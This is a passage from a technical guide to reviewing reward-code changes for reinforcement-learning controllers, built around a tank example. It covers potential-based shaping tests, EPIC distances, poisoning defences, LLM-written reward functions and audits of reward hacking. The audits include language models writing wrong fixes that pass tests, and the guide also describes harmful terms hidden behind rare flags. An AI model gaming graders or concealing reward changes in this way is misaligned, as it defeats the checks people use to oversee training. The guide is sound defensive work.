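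In an example with four states in a row, the attacker's policy had a true score of −0.42 in discounted reward per step. The defence scored 0.03 and the best policy scored 0.34, so the defence recovered a little over half of the loss.

How the defence compares with the attacker's policy depends on the plant. If actions don't affect which states the agent visits, the remaining loss is at most half the undefended loss, plus whatever the defence gives up under the altered reward. In other plants, a condition on the policies' visits to different states may fail. Banihashem and colleagues prove that when it does, the defence can be worse than no defence by an arbitrarily large amount, depending on the true reward.

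The agent also has to guess an upper limit for the attacker's margin. If the guess is too low, the defence returns the attacker's policy and gives no protection. If it is too high and nobody has altered the reward, the defence may reject the best policy. The agent can't tell from the rewards alone which case it is in.

The tests used plants with 4, 9 and 18 states. Random noise added after the attack weakened the defence, because the suspicious rivals no longer trailed by exactly the same margin. Banihashem and colleagues left neural networks and attackers who anticipate the defence for later work.

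A code reviewer is usually in a better position than this agent because they can compare the new reward code with the old. The defence is more relevant when a team downloads an environment with its reward code and has no trusted earlier version. Even then, the guarantee wouldn't cover a term like Change 3, which adds 10 where opening loses only 2 in reward, making it much larger than the smallest attack. An honest mistake need not be the smallest possible change either.

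### Sampling the condition on purpose

A reviewer who knows about the flag can fix this by sampling flagged states far more often than they occur in the plant, since EPIC allows any coverage distribution. The table shows EPIC distances on possible transitions for three samples. The table includes the conditional term from the section on testing equivalence, which gives 9.9 for reaching the low level with the flag on and subtracts it later.

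| Added term | Flag on in 0.01% of states | Flag on in half | Flag always on | Policy ordering changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change 3 | 0.035 | 0.83 | 1 | yes |
| Bonus of 10 if the flag is on at the next step | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0 | no |
| Conditional term with potential form | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Change 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

Oversampling the flag doesn't cause false alarms for shaping, because shaping cancels under any distribution. But mixing flagged and unflagged states equally raises the harmless bonus's score from 0.05 to 0.63. Calculating one distance with the flag always on and another with it always off works better. Change 3 then gets distances of 1 and 0, which a single average of 0.035 would hide. The 1 matches the regret of 200 that follows if the flag stays on, and the 0 confirms that the change does nothing when the flag is off.

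Using a separate distance for each condition also makes K manageable. When the sample contains only flagged states, K no longer depends on how rare the flag is, only on the level and the action. The bound is still too loose to guarantee a small regret for Change 3, and it should not guarantee one.

Even with a broad sample, it is necessary to know the condition that triggers a term. Gleave and colleagues sampled PointMaze very broadly by drawing every coordinate at random, but Mirage's distance was only 0.00006. The same problem arises in a plant with many sensors. If a term depends on three sensors having particular readings, and each has ten levels, only one in 1,000 uniformly drawn states meets the condition, so most of the sampling effort goes into states unrelated to the change.

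A reviewer who knows only part of the condition may still miss the term. For example, the term might require both the maintenance flag and an unusual temperature. If the reviewer sets the flag in half the samples but never includes that temperature, no number of samples will reveal the term, and a distance of zero would not distinguish it from a harmless change.

With reward code, the reviewer can often read the condition in the added line and sample it directly. If the added term comes from a neural network, there is no such line to read, and the reviewer may have to search for the condition by training a controller to collect as much of the added term as possible. Like Mirage, this search can find conditions that the controller can reach, but not a rare flag that only the operators can switch on.

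## Using the tools in a code review

A reviewer who has the source code of both versions can follow this procedure:

1. Isolate the added term by calling the old and new reward code on the same inputs and subtracting.
2. List every branch of the added term and every variable it reads. Clipping, table lookups and comparisons multiplied into the reward all count as branches, even without an "if". Three independent conditions give eight combinations to test, however rarely the plant produces them.
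3. Test the whole term for potential form. If it fails, test the branches separately and in groups, and set aside whatever passes. Starting with the whole term matters because two branches can each fail alone and still cancel each other.
4. For the part that fails, measure the distance between the old and new rewards on transitions where the condition holds.
5. Train controllers on both rewards and compare them with the condition on and off.

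If a change passes step 3, it doesn't alter the best policy for any plant, as long as the training code meets the conditions for shaping. A failure only means that the review has to continue. Step 4 shows how much the change matters under a condition the reviewer already knows about. Only step 5 shows what training finds, and its result applies to one plant and one training setup.

Looking at what is left after removing the shaping also helps. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) describes a way to simplify a reward so that a person can read it. One test used a grid with a reward of 1 on a single goal square. Adding shaping based on the distance to the goal made the reward hard to understand. The preprocessing recovered something close to the original, and it also worked on random shaping. These grids are small enough to show the whole reward in one picture, which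 isn't possible for most plants.

### Sampling inside a branch

Step 4 can go wrong if the sample is too narrow. Change 3 adds reward only when the controller opens the valve with the maintenance flag on. In the tank's model, the original reward is −1 on all of those transitions, so the correlation is undefined if the sample contains nothing else. The sample also has to include transitions where the controller holds with the flag on, which gives the distance of 1 calculated earlier.

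Change 2 needs a broader sample. It rewards going from low to normal, so a reviewer might sample only transitions that start at the low level. The canonical rewards there are +1.76 for holding and −1.76 for opening, compared with +1 and −1 under the original reward. The two sets of rewards correlate perfectly, so the distance is 0. A sample that starts only at the normal level also gives 0. The harm comes from moving between the levels, and the distance of 0.31 appears only when the sample includes transitions that start at each level.

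The reviewer should therefore fix only the parts of the condition that the controller can't influence, such as the flag, and vary everything else.

### Comparing trained controllers

For step 5, the reviewer should start many training runs with the condition already on, which gives the learner practice in those states without changing how the plant works. Making the flag come on more often would also give it practice, but in general that changes the transition probabilities and may change the best policy.

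The comparison needs several runs on both the old and new rewards to distinguish a bad reward from unreliable training. If ten runs on the new reward show no unwanted behaviour, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

The table shows the procedure applied to the tank. The last two columns give the expected return of the new best policy, measured by the original reward. Always holding earns 100.

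| Change | What the added term reads | Potential form? | EPIC distance, possible transitions | Return, flag kept off | Return, flag kept on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change 1 | Both levels | yes | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Change 2 | Both levels | no | 0.31 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Change 3 | Flag and action | no | 0 with the flag off, 1 with it on | 100 | −100 |
| Change 4 | Action | no | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The reviewer can approve Change 1 after step 3. Change 2 should go back to its author, who can rewrite the bonus as a potential. Change 4 is safe in this tank, but the approval doesn't apply to a plant where opening has a different effect.

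Change 3 makes the controller open the valve during maintenance, as its author said it would. The procedure shows how large that effect is, but only someone who knows the plant can say whether it is wanted.

### Inputs missing from the state

The theory covers rewards that depend only on s, a and s', but reward code can read other inputs. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the reward function also received a step counter and a dictionary that kept its contents until the end of the run. The dictionary made it possible for the function to give a bonus only once.

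A reviewer can look for hidden inputs by calling the code repeatedly with the same s, a and s' but different histories. If the results differ, something is missing from the state. This can miss an input that doesn't vary during the test, so the list from step 2 is still necessary.

The remedy is to add the missing input to the state. If Change 2 gives its bonus of 3 only for the first recovery, the state must record whether the bonus has been given. The term still fails the potential test, and the best policy is now to open once, recover and then hold forever. This policy loses 2 under the original reward, compared with 100.5 for the repeatable bonus. Wang and colleagues note that a one-time bonus prevents repeated accumulation but can still change the ranking of runs.

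*Beyond Pixels* (2026) describes a way to reward milestones in robot tasks without this problem. The state includes the number of milestones reached, and the potential is the sum of their bonuses. For the tank, the potential would be 0 before the first recovery and 3.03 after it. The recovery then adds 3 to the reward, and every later step subtracts 0.03. After discounting, these subtractions exactly cancel the bonus, so the detour no longer increases the return.

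Reward code that reads a clock or a file is harder to review. If Change 4 reads the wear charge from a settings file, the review covers only the value in the file that day. A charge of 0.5 is harmless, but a charge of −2.5 would be a bonus, and opening would become the best action. The file should go through the same review as the code. The code should take any clock reading as an explicit argument so that the reviewer can test different times.

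Running reward code in a restricted environment prevents many of these surprises. Wang and colleagues allowed their generated functions only a short list of built-in operations, mostly basic mathematics. This can block access to files and clocks, but it doesn't remove the hidden state in a dictionary that the program deliberately passes in.

### Changes outside the reward code

Behaviour can also change when the reward code stays the same. One of the sanity checks in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) is whether a project has fully described its task, including the termination conditions, discount factor and time step length. The tank example shows how much these can matter.

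- Observations: suppose the controller can't see the maintenance flag. Change 3 then adds 10p to opening on average, which isn't enough to make opening the better action unless p is above 0.2. If a later change adds the flag to the observations, the controller can learn to open whenever the flag is on.
- Termination: suppose the team has subtracted 2 from every reward, which is harmless in a task that never ends. Holding forever is now worth −100. If a later change ends the run when the level becomes low, opening immediately is worth −3 and becomes the best policy.
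- Discounting: a recovery bonus of 2.1 leaves holding as the best policy at γ = 0.95, where the threshold is 2.105. At γ = 0.99, the threshold is 2.02, so the same bonus makes the controller alternate.

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that someone who tampers with a simulator can give a controller unwanted behaviour without changing or even observing its rewards. None of the tests on reward code would detect this, so the simulator needs checking as well.

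It therefore makes sense to freeze everything else while the reward is under review. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI agent fixed the observations, action mapping, reset and termination rules, training settings and evaluation before searching for a reward. Each candidate reward started with a new policy and new normalisation statistics, so nothing learned under one reward carried over to the next. If any frozen part changes later, the earlier approval no longer holds and the reviewer should repeat steps 3 to 5.

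### How many ordinary changes would fail

Rejecting every term without potential form would block Changes 2 and 3, but it would also block much ordinary work. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* reviews 19 papers that train driving controllers. Thirteen clearly rewarded behaviour thought to help, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes, and two more arguably did. Of the ten papers examined in detail, eight used such terms, and none of the eight separated them from the true reward or discussed whether they preserved the best policy.

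Suppose a team makes 200 reward changes a year, two of them harmful, and 13 in 19 of the others fail the potential test. The test flags about 137 changes, fewer than 2% of them harmful. Doing ten training runs on the old reward and ten on the new one for each flagged change would take about 2,740 runs a year. If step 4 clears nine in ten of the flagged harmless changes and neither of the harmful ones, about 16 changes remain, and they need about 320 runs.

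These figures are only illustrative. The 13 in 19 figure is for complete reward functions in research papers, and the rate for individual edits might be quite different. Nobody seems to know how many harmless changes step 4 would clear in practice.

Some of the alarms would also be justified for reasons unrelated to tampering. Nine of the driving rewards could be used to compare a car that stays parked with one that crashes halfway to its destination, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher score.

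A team can reduce alarms by keeping shaping separate from the true reward, as *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* recommends. The potential test then applies only to the shaping. Changes to the true reward, such as a new penalty for valve wear, go through a different review because they are supposed to change what the controller optimizes. Reporting returns under both the original and edited rewards during training exposes some problems early. For Change 2, the expected return would be about 149 under the edited reward and −0.5 under the original.

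### Reward code written by language models

The amount of reward code is likely to grow because language models can write it. Eureka, the best-known system, gives a language model the environment's source code and a task description. The model writes a batch of reward functions, Eureka trains a controller on each, and the model revises the most promising functions using a summary of the training results. According to *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, Eureka's rewards beat expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. The survey also covers Text2Reward, which can revise its code using human feedback and matched or beat expert-written rewards on most of 17 tasks.

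*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out that Eureka still needs a predefined measure of success. The search can't select against behaviour the measure misses. Suppose the measure scores tank controllers by their average return, with the flag on in one step out of 10,000. A controller trained with Change 3 would score 99.98 instead of 100, and the search would probably treat the two scores as equal.

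Reviewing every candidate by hand isn't realistic, since Eureka generates 16 per round by default. *RF-Agent* (2026) kept that default when comparing Eureka with a newer search method. A program could run the potential test on every candidate, and a person could review the final winner.

The required format for a reward function can rule out potential-based shaping. In *EvoNav* (2026), a language model evolves reward functions for robots that move through crowds. Each function takes the current state and returns a number. The starting example combines a bonus for success, a penalty for collisions and a "shaping term" such as the negative distance to the goal. Potential-based shaping needs the potentials of two consecutive states, so these functions can't compute it unless the current state also stores the previous one. Almost every candidate in such a search would therefore fail the potential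 test.

Wang and colleagues studied generated rewards that have no such guarantee. In their study, first released in May 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote reward functions that could include uncorrected bonuses and penalties for standing still. They didn't count how many terms lacked potential form. In one condition, the model wrote a single function. In another, it could revise the function up to three times after short training runs, and it received a warning when the results matched a known type of failure.

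The table shows the average success rate over the last 100 episodes of training, with ten runs per condition.

| Task | No added reward | One generated function | Generated and revised | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key and open a door (8×8 grid) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Find a key along a corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Cross a gap in lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
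| Cross four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

In the first two tasks, a rule against non-potential terms would have blocked rewards that produced large gains. In the other two, every added reward lowered the average success rate. The study didn't test a potential-based version, so it doesn't show whether the gains required breaking the rule.

The benefit of revision is also less certain than it appears in the table, because the model received more guidance in the revision condition. Wang and colleagues later gave both conditions the same instructions and tested three language models on the first two tasks. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

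One of their automatic warnings could help a reviewer. It appears when the average shaped reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, which suggests that the agent is collecting bonuses without finishing the task. But the warning can raise false alarms. When they removed it in a small test with three runs, success on the corridor task rose from 71% to 100%, possibly because the warning had been triggering unnecessary revisions.

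Bahrpeyma lists automatic structural checks of generated rewards, searches for counterexamples and generation restricted to potential-based terms as directions for future research.

### Accepting only potentials

An alternative is to stop authors from writing shaping terms at all. The author, whether a person or a language model, submits only a function Φ, and trusted code turns it into a reward. That code would:

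- calculate Φ once on arrival in a state, store the number and subtract the same number on leaving;
- read γ from the training configuration;
- set the potential to zero at terminal states and handle time limits in the way the training algorithm requires;
- reject values of Φ outside a fixed range.

If the code stores the number, the added rewards cancel over an endless run, leaving only minus the first stored number, whatever the later numbers are. So even if Φ reads a clock or stored history, it can't change the ranking of policies, provided its values stay within the fixed range and the first one doesn't depend on the controller. Such a Φ can still make learning harder, because the learner receives rewards it can't predict from the state.

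Müller and Kudenko's method already works much like this. The vision-language model's judgements affect only the potential, and fixed code calculates the shaping reward. They argue that wrong judgements can therefore slow learning but not change the best policy, which lets them use smaller and less accurate models. They report faster learning in two sets of simulated robot tasks.

That tolerance for errors matters because automated guidance can be quite poor. Hounwanou and colleagues asked a 14-billion-parameter language model to split 20 grid tasks into subgoals. It found about 55% of the subgoals a person had listed, and in its eight-subgoal plans, an average of 5.3 subgoals matched nothing on the list. If each subgoal carried an ordinary bonus, the agent could earn rewards for all the irrelevant ones.

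However, the trusted code has to do the subtraction itself. Hounwanou and colleagues' software includes 26 unit tests, one of which checks the theorem on a two-state task. To catch the error in how their method handles a change of subgoal, a test would need to include a run where the agent completes one subgoal and starts the next.

The potential in *Beyond Pixels* is easier to review than one stored in a neural network because it is symbolic code that a reviewer can read. An optimisation algorithm tunes the numbers in the code, such as thresholds and weights.

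For the tank, this rule would accept Change 1 and prevent anyone from submitting Changes 2, 3 and 4 as shaping. Change 2's author could still submit the potential-based version of the recovery bonus. Change 4 has no potential-based version, because a charge for wear is a real cost that no potential can represent. The same applies to a new safety limit, a change in energy prices or a correction to the original reward. These changes would still need a full review, and someone could try to disguise a harmful term as one of them.

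The rule also doesn't guarantee good training results, since valid shaping can make learning slower or less reliable. Φ is a program, so it should run on a copy of the state, without permission to change anything else in the training system.

### Evidence from testing reward checkers

Searches of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study of EPIC, DARD or STARC on deliberately altered reward code, although an older or less visible one may exist. The closest recent evidence comes from training language models, many of which now learn from programs that check mathematical answers or run tests on code. A mistake in one of these programs has the same effect as a mistake in reward code. The results don't carry over directly to a controller for a physical plant, but they show how well different reward tests work.

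In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) tested checkers by fuzzing, which means feeding them many deliberately awkward inputs. He wrote checkers with known bugs and stricter versions without them, then ran both on the same answers. The buggy versions accepted 83% of wrong mathematical answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs, while the strict versions accepted none. A simple random search exploited the buggy mathematics checker within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials, and within four in all 100.

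Ray planted the bugs in these toy tasks, so the percentages don't show how common such bugs are. The useful part for a reviewer is comparing two versions on the same inputs, as in step 1. Ray's tests used the strict version as the reference, and a reviewer can use the old reward unless the change is meant to correct it.

In a larger audit of real training tasks, *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked language models to write incorrect software fixes that would still pass a task's tests. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22% of 49 tasks, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 58%. The result of such a search therefore depends on how capable the searcher is, so a failed search is weak evidence that a reward is safe.

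Rajan also found that language models were unreliable at repairing these tasks. Of 105 new tests with a clear result, 62% rejected the correct fix. A language model judged seven of eight tasks to be repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. A reviewer should likewise run the changed reward code rather than rely on a model's assessment of it.

Rajan also tested the graders without an attacker, by damaging correct scientific outputs in known ways and checking whether the task's grader rejected them. Five of 40 graders accepted outputs that they should have rejected, and the attacks had found none of these five faults. The equivalent for reward code would be to make a good run of the plant worse in a known way and check that the reward falls.

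*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) used formal proof instead. The system separately translates a task's description and its tests into a formal language, then tries to prove that no program can satisfy both. On coding tasks with deliberately corrupted tests, the system with GPT-5.6 Sol proved a conflict in 51%, wrongly reported no conflict in 8%, and gave no verdict on about 35%. A language model acting as judge wrongly reported no conflict in 40%. On uncorrupted tasks, the system raised false alarms on 6%, compared with 2% for the judge.

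A proof of this kind applies to the translation, which may not match the original task. People checked 60 of the proofs and judged 52 to be faithful. The potential test has a similar limit if the reviewer runs it on a simplified model of the reward code.

Checks before training also miss faults that appear only once a capable learner starts looking for rewards. *Avalon-M1* (2026) audited its training environments before launch, but still merged 305 fixes across 114 code repositories during the run. Before adding defences, *LEGO-RL* (2026) found that the grader applied the correct solution itself in 2.5% of cases, so the reward didn't depend on what the agent had done.

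For the tank, the equivalent is to keep logging the added term after approval, with a separate total for each branch. If Change 2 had been approved by mistake, the log would show the controller receiving the recovery bonus on every second step, a clear sign that it is lowering the level on purpose.
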